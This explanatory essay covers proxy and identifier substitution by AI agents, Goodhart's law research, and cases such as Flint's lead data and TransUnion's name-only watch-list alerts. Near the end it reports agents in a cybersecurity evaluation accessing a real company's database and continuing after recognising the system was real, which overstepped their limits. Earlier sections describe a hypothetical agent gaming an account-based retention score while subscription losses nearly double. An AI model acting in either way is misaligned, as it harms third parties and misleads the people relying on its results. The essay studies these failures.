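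Karayannidis tested the rules on 100 worked examples in a database, and the inferred grain was right every time. This is good evidence for the rules, but it doesn't measure how many of an agent's mistakes CalcG would catch.

### One wrong argument

Gurram's main experiment measured how much damage one wrong but valid value can do. Seven language models worked on tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Each model did each of its tasks twice, once normally and once with an altered first tool call. To alter the call, the test software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value after the model wrote it. The altered call might look up Manchester instead of London, or another patient's record. The model then received the result of the altered call and continued the task.

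Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In many of these pairs, the model either executed no tool call or wrote one that the tool rejected, so the wrong value could not do harm. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models answered 277 of these tasks correctly without the change, and got 186 of those (67%) wrong with it.

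The results for the smaller group are descriptive, because Gurram selected it by what happened in the altered runs. The models are also old now, and most of the planted values were wrong at the right level of detail rather than too coarse. An agent that looks up Manchester instead of London might notice the wrong city in the result, but an agent that counts accounts gets back a number with no such clue, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

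The experiment also shows why a reviewer needs the log of executed calls. Of the 286 answers that went from right to wrong across all pairs, 157 came from runs that never executed the call with the right value. In 152 of those runs, the model had written the correct arguments, so a reviewer who read only what the model wrote would have found nothing wrong. The test software deliberately caused this discrepancy between the written and executed calls, but a firm's own software could cause one too, for instance if it converts each subscription number to an account number before passing a request to the billing system.

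Gurram scored the runs with a validator, a program that checks four things against a known correct answer: which tools the agent called, which arguments the system executed, what state the system ended up in, and whether the right tool results support the values in the answer. A panel of three language models also judged the same answers by majority vote. The two methods found very different effects:

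| Runs compared | Rise in errors according to the validator | Rise in errors according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs | 22.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 376 pairs whose calls executed cleanly | 44.7 points | 9.6 points |

The panel did poorly largely because it compared each answer with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", rather than with the correct result, so it couldn't tell whether a temperature was really Mumbai's. A model that had the log and the correct values might do much better. If the firm uses a model to review the March figure, it should provide the query, the schema and the contract, because the model can't detect the mistake from the request and the percentage alone.

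A validator can also have a faulty answer key. For 360 of 945 tasks (38%), the benchmark's stored sequence of correct calls contradicted the question the agent received. Gurram had to rebuild the key from the questions before using it.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

A reviewer can't check a report just by looking for its numbers in the agent's files, because a number found there may come from a different result than the one the report describes. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines papers from a benchmark in which AI agents ran experiments and wrote up the results. It reports a comparison, done by hand, of 256 numbers from 18 submissions with the agents' files. Of these, 45 turned out not to be results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result the submission described, 47 came from a different result, and only 6 had no source in the files.

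Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real but mislabeled. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated the share at 81%. In one case, a paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and in another, a paper gave the baseline's score as the new method's. Some papers reported the result of a single run as the average of three, which also substitutes the wrong level, but a finer one instead of a coarser one.

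When a check accepted any number that appeared somewhere in the files, it let through between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It would also accept the March figure, because the agent's output contains 8.75%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the name and location of the matching value in the files. It approves the number only if enough words match and slightly altered versions of the number don't match as well. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 (92%) had the right source.

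However, the program approved only about a third of the numbers it should have, and most of the numbers it left unapproved were fine. A missing approval is a reason for a person to check the number, but it isn't evidence of a mistake.

The researchers gave the same evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers and none of the six without a source. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong result, an error that is more common than a missing source and closer to a substituted identifier. The two methods work well together. Of the 129 numbers the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods approved 52, and 51 of those were right.

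Neither method is likely to catch the March error if the agent's labels are vague. If its file stores 8.75% as "customer_cancellation_rate", the label matches the request almost word for word. A program or a person could notice the mismatch if the column were called "share_of_accounts_fully_cancelled".

### Errors carried through a long analysis

A substituted identifier can also make later figures wrong, even when their own queries contain no mistake. Suppose the agent builds a table of "customers" with one row per account early in a session. Seven requests later, the firm asks for monthly revenue per customer, which for the contract again means revenue per subscription. The agent divides $30,000 by 800 accounts and reports $37.50, although the right answer is $30. A reviewer who checks only the last query will miss the error, because the division is correct.

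*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on analyses of this kind. It used 68 tasks built from public data-analysis notebooks, with about 33 requests in each. The agent kept its variables and earlier results throughout a task, and many requests relied on definitions from much earlier. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task, though this may be partly because later requests were more complex.

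Errors in managing a long analysis made up 52% to 69% of the failures, depending on the model. In the largest group, steps were correct in themselves but used a wrong result from an earlier request. The benchmark doesn't record how many of these began with a wrong identifier. Another AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, sorted the failures, and the researchers found that its labels agreed substantially with human judgments.

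The agents also took fewer steps per request as the tasks went on, which left less room for checking earlier work. The tables an agent builds at the start of a session are therefore the best place to look for a substitution. A reviewer who finds one there needs to recompute every later figure that used the table, including those whose queries look right.

Correcting the table in the same session may not be enough, since the agent can still have variables calculated from the old one. The researchers tried clearing the agent's variables once partway through a task. This helped slightly where the agent had been doing badly or moderately well, but hurt considerably where it had been doing well, probably because correct results were lost too. Restarting from the source tables therefore makes most sense after a check has found an error. The new request should name the required identifier, or the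 agent may build the same table again.

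## What changes when the substitute is optimised

In the March case, counting accounts has no effect on the customers. The same 130 subscriptions have ended either way, so a reviewer who notices the mistake can recompute the figure. That changes once somebody tries to improve the figure, for example because the firm pays a bonus for a lower rate, ranks its branches by it, or gives it to another agent as a target. People and agents may then act in ways that change how accounts relate to subscriptions.

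### Groups scored by their true average

Selecting on a coarser identifier doesn't have to be misleading. Suppose a firm sells in several countries and scores each country by the share of its subscriptions that customers renew. The firm wants to try a new product on loyal customers, so it picks the country with the highest score, 92%. A subscription drawn at random from that country has a 92% chance of renewal, as the score indicates.

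In general, let U(x) be the value of a thing x, and let M(x) be the true average of U over everything in x's group. Then

E[U | M = m] = m for every score m.

This holds however strict the selection is, because the members of every group with score m average m.

The firm loses only information about differences within the group. If half of the chosen country's subscriptions are business plans with a 98% renewal rate and half are private plans with an 86% rate, the firm would have picked the business plans if it had data by plan type. It misses that better choice, but the country it picks does as well as it expected.

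The argument holds only if the score is the group's true average, the firm takes the whole group or draws from it at random, and the group's make-up stays the same afterwards. The 8.75% from March doesn't meet the first condition because it is based on whether each account cancelled everything, so an account that dropped two of its three subscriptions counts the same as one that dropped none.

### How the relationship breaks

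*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four mechanisms, all of which can affect a coarse identifier.

The regressional mechanism comes from noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for good luck. Luck matters most in small groups. In the earlier example of 50 branches that all have a true cancellation chance of 13%, each branch has about a 6% chance of losing none of its 20 subscriptions in a month, so about three of the 50 will have a perfect record. A firm that picks one of these as its best branch should still expect that branch to lose 13% of its subscriptions the next month.

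Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental mechanism and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. This holds in their model, where the measure equals the goal plus independent noise. A true group average is also inexact, but its errors cancel out within each group, so the items it selects are, on average, as good as it predicts.

In the extremal mechanism, the most extreme scores come from unusual cases in which the familiar relationship doesn't hold. Suppose each subscription has a 13% chance of ending, independently of the others. An account with one subscription has a 13% chance of cancelling everything, an account with three has a 0.2% chance, and an account with ten almost never does. In branches with small accounts, the account rate may follow subscription losses closely. But if the firm searches all its branches for the lowest account rate, it will find those with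 large accounts, where customers may be dropping subscriptions as fast as anywhere else.

The causal mechanism operates when an intervention to improve the measure changes its relationship to the target. If the firm adds a free subscription to every account, few accounts will cancel everything, but paid subscriptions will end as before. Even a useful intervention can make the measure less informative. Suppose service outages increase both account and subscription losses. Once the firm fixes the outages, both rates improve, but the remaining differences in account rate between branches depend more on factors such as account size.

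In the adversarial mechanism, somebody else with different goals, who controls which subscriptions belong to which account, can improve the score without keeping any customer who would have left. Suppose a manager who gets a bonus for a low account rate knows in February which 70 single-subscription customers are about to leave. The manager merges each of their accounts with the account of a customer who is staying, which leaves the firm with 730 accounts. None of these cancels everything in March, so the rate falls from 8.75% to zero, but the same 130 subscriptions end.

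### An agent that improves its score while losses rise

Suppose the firm now assigns an agent to retain customers, and scores it each month on the share of accounts that cancel everything. The agent has a limited budget for discounts. A discount improves that month's score if it stops a customer from cancelling their only subscription, but has no effect on the score if it stops a customer with three subscriptions from dropping one or two of them.

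An agent that pursues the score will therefore spend the budget on the single accounts. Say this halves their losses, and each of the 100 neglected triple accounts drops two subscriptions:

| | March | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Single accounts that cancel | 70 | 35 |
| Subscriptions dropped by triple accounts | 60 | 200 |
| The agent's score: accounts that cancel everything | 70/800 = 8.75% | 35/800 = 4.4% |
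| Subscriptions lost | 130/1,000 = 13% | 235/1,000 = 23.5% |

The score has halved while the losses have nearly doubled. A correction based on the March data wouldn't reveal this. In March, the subscription rate was about 1.5 times the account rate, so applying the same ratio to the new score would give estimated losses of 6.5%.

The reversal can happen with less neglect than this. With 35 single accounts lost, total losses exceed the original 130 once the triple accounts drop more than 95 subscriptions, or about one each.

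Other account-based figures would have given little warning. The share of accounts that cancelled anything rises from 16.25% to 16.9%, and the average share cancelled per account rises from 11.25% to 12.7%. A manager could easily take either increase for an ordinary monthly fluctuation.

### Proxies that leave something out

The agent neglected the part of the firm's goal that its score left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this happens under fairly general assumptions. In their model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world. Resources are limited, so the features can't all increase indefinitely. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the features and omits the rest. The robot then raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

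If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. No feature can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, optimising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero,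 so the total falls to about 14.1.

In the retention example, the score omits the first two subscriptions that each triple account drops. At worst, 200 subscriptions are lost this way, because a third loss from the same account would count as a full cancellation. The triple accounts in the table above therefore end up where the theorem predicts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, in which optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. This requires that some omitted feature can fall low enough, and that a condition called compactness holds, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), was published at NeurIPS, whose meta-review is favourable overall but mentions concerns about how far the results apply to current real-world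 settings.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition, because it doesn't guarantee harm when the omitted features can't fall very far. In Neth's example, the world's value is happiness plus beauty, and an agent maximises happiness alone until beauty reaches zero and happiness reaches about 4.25. The total falls if both started at 3 but rises if both started at 2. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can do damage under those functions too.

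Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than at the start.

The firm can check this condition before it deploys the agent. If the triple accounts lose 200 subscriptions, total losses are at least 20%, even if the agent keeps every customer with a single subscription. That is worse than the 13% in March, so Actual Balance holds and the firm shouldn't let an agent maximise this score.

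With fewer triple accounts, the same score might be harmless. Suppose the firm has 940 single accounts and 20 triple accounts, and both kinds cancel at the same rates as in March. The firm loses 94 + 12 = 106 subscriptions a month. If the agent halves the losses among single accounts and each triple account drops two subscriptions, the firm loses 47 + 40 = 87, so it is better off even though the agent still neglects the triple accounts.

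These results describe where optimisation ends up, and as Neth points out, they don't show how long it takes to get there. An agent with a weak incentive or a short assignment might improve both rates and stop before it does any harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted features constant or regularly updating the proxy. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring features that people often leave out because they are hard to measure. This objection matters less for a coarse identifier, since the finer identifier is often in the same table. The firm can score the agent on subscriptions instead. If it has a reason to keep the account score, it can track subscription losses separately and stop the agent when they rise, which is close to another remedy Neth discusses.

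### Weak and strong forms of the law

The harm from selection also depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines this with the model introduced earlier, M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy. Pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law, and harmful in the strong form.

Suppose the goal and the discrepancy are independent. If both follow a bell curve, extreme discrepancies are rare, and the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero very slowly. But if the goal has a maximum and the discrepancy follows a power law, under which extreme values are far more common, the correlation can become negative. The highest scores then come mostly from huge discrepancies, so as selection gets stricter, the top candidates' average value on the goal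 falls back to that of a random pick.

The paper gives a rough limit on how strictly one can safely select in the power-law case. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, the limit is the top 49%. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Under bell curves, the paper's corresponding rule allows picking roughly one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. The firm therefore needs to know how often large errors occur, as well as the correlation, to judge how strictly it can select on a measure.

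For coarse identifiers, the assumption of independence is a problem. When every member of a group gets the group's average, the better members score too low and the worse members too high, so the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to such cases. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance, with the goal varying more than the discrepancy. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, candidates that score above a high threshold m have an average goal value of about

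(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

If the errors are independent, c is zero, and with a = 1 and b = 0.25 the selected candidates deliver 80% of the threshold. If the scores are true group averages, c = −b and the fraction equals 1. This matches the averaging argument, because the candidates the firm selects are then worth what their scores indicate.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call the bell-curve case "benign", because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure among the top candidates disappears. They also redefine "weak" to mean that the goal stays short of its maximum, and "strong" to mean that it falls to its minimum. A bounded goal with power-law errors is strong in the earlier paper but weak under these definitions, so whether a case counts as "strong Goodhart" depends on which paper's definitions apply.

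They also construct an example in which large discrepancies tend to accompany low values of the goal. Optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when extreme discrepancies are rarer. The results for independent errors would suggest the opposite, so knowing how common extreme errors are isn't enough to predict the effect of optimisation.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy backfires in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. They randomly generated pairs of reward functions, used one as the true goal, and built proxies by mixing the two. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

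The researchers explain that a slightly wrong proxy often has the same best strategy as the true goal. Once the two differ by more than a critical amount, the optimiser switches to another strategy. The 19.3% figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the rewards were generated, so it doesn't estimate the risk for a firm that scores an agent on accounts. It suggests that reversals are common but not inevitable.

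### Surrogation

In the retention example, a manager who remembered that accounts were only a stand-in could have compared the score with subscription losses. But managers tend to treat a measure as if it were the goal it represents, which researchers in management accounting call "surrogation". A manager who has read the account rate every month for a year may come to think of it as customer retention, and see no reason to look further when it improves to 4.4%.

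Choi, Hecht and Tayler tested this in two experiments in *Lost in translation* (2012). They found that managers tend to use measures as surrogates for strategy, but less so when their pay depends on several measures of the same strategic goal. The tendency persisted without the incentive, and even when pursuing the measure had a cost, so it isn't just a way of earning a bonus. The proposed explanation is the attribute substitution that Kahneman and Frederick described.

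This is a reason for the firm to report account and subscription losses together. Two account-based measures would help less. If managers were paid on the share of accounts that cancelled everything and the share that cancelled anything, they would still have no incentive to stop a customer who had already dropped one subscription from dropping another.

Something similar can happen in a trained agent without any change in anyone's beliefs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give some credit for an intermediate step as well as for the final goal. In its main example, the proxy reward for the final goal is 20 times the reward for the intermediate step. But an agent that reaches the final goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, while an agent that stays at the intermediate step collects the smaller reward continuously. Staying gives a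 higher average reward, so the agent never pursues the final goal. Keeping an account open is likewise a step towards keeping its subscriptions, and even a small reward for open accounts could have a large effect on an agent's behaviour.

### Is a single substitution Goodhart's law?

The March error was only a specification error under the narrow view of Goodhart's law described earlier. The same is true under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because nobody had selected on the account figure.

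The opposing view is that selection took place earlier, when developers trained the model. Suppose they rewarded answers that human judges accepted. A judge who saw the March request and the answer "8.75%" would have had no reason to object. Training does not discourage the substitution if judges accept plausible wrong answers as readily as right ones, and it encourages the substitution if they also prefer a quick percentage to a question about a contract.

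*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives a general argument that supports this view. Developers can't fully express what they want in a training objective, and they train on limited data, so models tend to learn shortcuts, which are simple patterns that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. For example, a model that learned to recognise insects in photographs with foliage may fail when the background is unusual. Similarly, an agent could learn to count accounts when asked for "customers" if that was usually right in training. Neth makes the related point that models trained on human feedback become sycophantic because users like sycophancy.

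But Maier and colleagues make a broad argument about AI and don't test how agents choose identifiers. A model could also have learned to treat "customers" as accounts by predicting text in which people use the word that way, without any judge approving its answers. The evidence that agents tend to finish tasks when they should ask is consistent with training for accepted answers being the cause, but doesn't establish it.

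The disagreement arises partly because people have different proxies in mind. One is the share of accounts, which stood in for the share of subscriptions and which nobody had tried to lower. The other is a judge's acceptance of an answer, which stands in for correctness and which training may have optimised heavily. The March error could therefore be a specification error in the firm's figure and also a result of Goodhart's law in the model's training.

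Researchers could settle the matter by training copies of one model differently, rewarding some copies for answers that judges accept without seeing the contract, and others for answers that use the count the contract requires. At several points during training, they would give every copy the same new requests, with data for which each way of counting produces a different result.

If selection for accepted answers causes the substitution, the agent should count accounts more often as that training continues, but copies trained on correct answers should not. Acceptance should also become a worse guide to correctness, as Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires. If the rate stays where it was before training, the habit came from the original model or from the wording of the requests. With 400 independent requests at each point, a rise from 30% to 45% would be more than four times its standard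 error of about 3.4 percentage points. Some requests should make a finer identifier look more plausible, to show whether training favours coarse identifiers or whichever ones look plausible.

A simpler experiment, which needs no training, could show whether selecting for acceptance favours the substitute. Researchers could generate several answers to each request with the same model and have a judge who hasn't seen the contract pick the best. Suppose 30% of the answers count accounts, and the judge always prefers those. Picking the best of four would then raise the share to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. If the judge is indifferent, the share stays at 30%. The experiment wouldn't show whether the model's earlier training had already favoured the substitute.

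The result would affect who has to fix the problem. If the only cause is an incomplete specification, the firm can prevent the error by defining its terms. If training for acceptance makes the error more common, the firm's definitions still help where they exist, but the developers also need to give their judges the information that shows which count is right.

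## Cases that passed unnoticed

People and ordinary software used wrong identifiers long before language-model agents existed, and some of those errors lasted for years. Three of the cases below involve people or ordinary software, and two involve agents. The last, at a company called PocketOS, is a useful contrast because it was discovered almost at once.

### Flint, Michigan

On April 25, 2014, the city of Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began supplying its roughly 99,000 residents from the Flint River. The city's treatment plant did nothing to control corrosion, so lead from old pipes and solder got into the tap water. Flint returned to Detroit's water on October 16, 2015.

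Finding out whether the change had harmed children required comparing blood tests from before and after it for the children who drank the city's water. The required identifier was therefore the water system that served each child's home, but the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services (MDHHS) used ZIP codes. Its *Blood Lead Level Test Results for Flint Zip Codes 48501-48507* (2015), for example, treats those seven codes as Flint.

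The choice was understandable, since these ZIP codes carry the city's name and, as Sadler (2019) points out in *Misalignment Between ZIP Codes and Municipal Boundaries*, ZIP codes are easy to get from surveys and medical records. But the postal service drew them for delivering mail. Sadler, a geographer who worked on the Flint data, explains in an article for The Conversation that only two of the residential codes, 48502 and 48503, lie wholly inside the city. Codes 48504 to 48507 are each split between Flint and neighbouring municipalities.

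ZIP code boundaries therefore don't match the city's, and the same mismatch occurs across Michigan. When Sadler overlaid maps of the state's 987 ZIP codes and 1,517 municipalities, he got 6,051 combinations, far more than if either had nested inside the other. A third of these combinations, however, cover less than a tenth of a square mile. About 49% of the population lived where the ZIP code's name didn't reliably identify the municipality.

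The city limits were only a stand-in for the water system too, but a harmless one, because the two boundaries almost coincide.

About a third of the homes with a Flint ZIP code lie outside the city, so for every 100 homes on the city's water, the state's figures included roughly 50 that weren't. A study by Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley Medical Center, and colleagues including Sadler makes it possible to estimate the effect on the rates. They compared blood tests of children under five from January to mid-September 2013 with tests from the same months of 2015, and counted a result as elevated if it showed at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

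| Children | Elevated in 2013 | Elevated in 2015 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the city | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.5 points |
| Outside the city, where the water hadn't changed | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5 points |
| Two-thirds from the city, one-third from outside (calculated) | 1.8% | 3.7% | 1.8 points |
| In Flint ZIP codes, from the team's first analysis | 2.1% | 4.0% | 1.9 points |

Including homes outside the city removes about a quarter of the rise. The calculated row assumes that the children who had blood tests were spread across the area as the homes were, which probably isn't quite right. The first analysis had 1,746 children in Flint ZIP codes and the later one had 1,473 in the city, so perhaps only one tested child in six lived outside the city.

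Michigan Public's *How zip codes hid the water crisis in Flint* fairly describes ZIP codes as one of the major flaws in the state's analysis, but they didn't hide the problem on their own. Hanna-Attisha's team also used ZIP codes in its September 2015 slides, *Pediatric Lead Exposure Flint Water* (last row of the table), and still found that the rate had nearly doubled, a statistically significant increase.

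The state's own figures had also risen. According to MDHHS (2015), 4.1% of Flint children aged six and under had elevated lead levels in the third quarter of 2013, and 7.5% did in the third quarter of 2014. In July 2015 the department nevertheless attributed the high readings to the season, since children are exposed to more lead in dust and soil in summer. That can't explain a difference between one summer and the next. That same month, one of the department's researchers had concluded that the rates for July, August and September 2014 were higher than random variation would produce.

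Substituting ZIP codes weakened the signal, and officials then misread what was left. A weaker signal is easier to explain away, especially since the rate had been even higher, 8.3%, in the third quarter of 2010. But an analyst who corrected only the ZIP codes and kept the seasonal explanation might well have reached the same conclusion.

The analysis passed the checks that people usually make. The blood tests were real, the percentages were correctly calculated, and the summer peak looked like those of earlier years. The governor's office relied on assurances from the department and the state's environmental regulator. It changed course only in early October 2015, when both departments acknowledged the extent of the problem, according to *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016), written by a task force the governor had appointed. The task force concluded that MDHHS had prolonged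 the crisis by failing to analyse and understand its own data in time, and by being reluctant to share those data with outside experts.

Hanna-Attisha announced her findings on September 24, 2015, and state officials disputed them. The next day she phoned Sadler, who located each child by home address, which the hospital already had on record, instead of by ZIP code.

Federal researchers later did much the same with the state's records. Kennedy, Yard and colleagues (2016), in *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, included only children whose homes were on the Flint system. The share of tests that were elevated rose from 3.1% in the year before the switch to 5.0% in the first eight months after it. After adjusting for age and season, they estimated that the odds of an elevated result were 46% higher in those months than before. They caution that an observational study can't attribute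 the whole increase to the water, but their work shows that the state could have made the right comparison with the data it already had.

Even the city is too coarse for some decisions. To decide where to deliver bottled water and filters first, officials needed to know which neighbourhoods were worst affected. In three wards with especially high lead in the water, the share of elevated tests rose from 4.0% to 10.6%, and in one of them it rose from 4.9% to 15.7%. The share fell in several other wards. But only about 740 children were tested across the nine wards in each period, or about 80 in a typical ward, so a few results could change a ward's rate a lot.

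### TransUnion's watch-list alerts

The US Treasury keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others it considers a threat to national security, and American businesses generally may not deal with anyone on it. In 2002 the credit bureau TransUnion began selling an add-on to its credit reports that warned businesses when a customer might be on the list. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software compared only the customer's first and last names with those on the list.

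The task required identifying an individual person, but the software matched credit files by name, a coarser identifier that many people can share. Suppose 200 Americans have the same first and last names as somebody on the list, and one of them is that person. The software flags all 200, so each alert has a 0.5% chance of being right. If the list also gives a date of birth, checking it would remove nearly all of the 199 false alerts, since people who share a name rarely share a date of birth.

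Names probably looked good enough because false alerts mainly harmed customers, not the businesses that bought the product. A business risked a penalty if it missed a real match, but lost at most a sale if an alert was false.

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer's credit check came back with an alert, and a salesman told Ramirez that he couldn't buy the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it instead. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, it first sent a copy without the alert, then a separate letter saying that his name was a potential match. He cancelled a trip to Mexico, consulted a lawyer, and sued the following year.

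The alert on his report would have passed a check that compared only names, because the names matched. TransUnion argued in court that it had called people only "potential" matches, which was literally true. The Supreme Court replied that a misleading statement of this kind does much the same harm as a false one. The 8.75% in the March example is misleading in the same way.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received a similar letter in the first seven months of 2011. During that period, TransUnion had sent businesses credit reports with alerts for 1,853 of them. It kept the alerts for the other 6,332 in its files, where no business saw them. A jury awarded the whole group more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had suffered the kind of harm that let them sue over the inaccurate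 alerts. The Court was deciding who could bring a claim, so its opinion doesn't give the total number of wrong alerts over the product's lifetime.

The error in the TransUnion case went only partly unnoticed. Businesses that bought the reports had little reason to question them, and people whose files contained an alert usually had no way to know. But the company had been warned. According to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent, another customer won a lawsuit she filed in 2005 after a car dealer received an alert about her. TransUnion then began to require an exact match of first and last names and to call the result a "potential match", but it still didn't compare dates of birth, middle initials or citizenship.

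The substitution therefore lasted at least nine years, and the company knew about it for the last few. A customer's complaint had already revealed the problem, so better checks wouldn't have been enough, and the company had to decide that false alerts were worth preventing.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The same pattern can occur with a quantity instead of an identifier. Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier appointments. Places are limited, so they use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial example of this software.

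The program needed to predict how sick each patient was going to be, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost is a sensible first guess because sicker people tend to cost more, and insurers already record costs for everyone in dollars, while nobody keeps a single number for health.

Two equally sick patients can have different costs if they receive different amounts of care. In the hospital's data, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, time off work and distrust of the health system, as well as differences in how doctors treat patients. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, even if, like this one, it doesn't use race as an input.

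The study covered about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The program automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The study then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

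Counting diagnosed illnesses can miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor. If Black patients went undiagnosed more often, the real gap would be larger than the one measured. The researchers also compared laboratory results and other measurements, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and found a gap in the same direction.

The program passed the obvious test. Its developers wanted to predict cost, and Black and White patients with the same score did go on to cost about the same. A statistician who compared predictions with outcomes would have found no bias, because the outcome was also cost. The error showed only when somebody compared the scores with a measure of health, which the program hadn't been built to predict.

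A more accurate model of the same target wouldn't have helped. The researchers trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, which differed only in what they predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients with the highest scores were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, 26.7% were. Specifying a different target changed the result far more than most technical improvements could.

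Hospitals and insurers relied on the scores to decide who got help. It isn't clear how long they had done so before 2019, but the data alone span three years. Outside researchers found the error because they had data on the program's inputs, its scores, and the patients' later health, which are rarely available together. They worked with the manufacturer, which reproduced the finding in a national set of 3.7 million patients. Adding a prediction of health to the prediction of cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

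Unlike the firm, which has subscription numbers, a hospital has no direct record of health need. Even the better program therefore predicts a proxy, and its developers have to keep checking whether that proxy has drifted from health need.

### A fictional company with a real namesake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which an agent mistook a real company for a fictional one. Anthropic was testing its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find secret information that the testers have hidden on another machine. Such exercises are supposed to take place entirely inside a simulated network. Irregular, the outside firm that supplied this one, had invented a target company whose name was also the domain name of an active website.

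The task required the model to tell the simulated machines from all others. The company's name wasn't enough to do this, because the invented company and a real one shared it. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found that it could reach the real company over the internet, and assumed this was its intended target. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm it found.

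In the terms used so far, the model relied on a coarser identifier and the result was a mix-up.

The testers had made this mistake much easier. They told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have access. A model that believes it can't reach the outside world has good reason to treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise, especially since these exercises often include realistic details. The testers also set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden information. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope.

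In all four runs, the model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system was real, but it continued anyway. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A shared name can explain why the model started on the wrong target, and a clearer identifier would have prevented that error. The name doesn't explain why the model carried on after it had evidence against its assumption. Preventing that requires a model that stops and asks when it finds it has misunderstood the task.

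In one of the other two incidents in the post, a different model, an internal research version, found such evidence late in its run. It noticed that a machine it had reached belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The account's owner was a finer identifier than any the model had been using. Anthropic warns against reading much into the difference between the models, since the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

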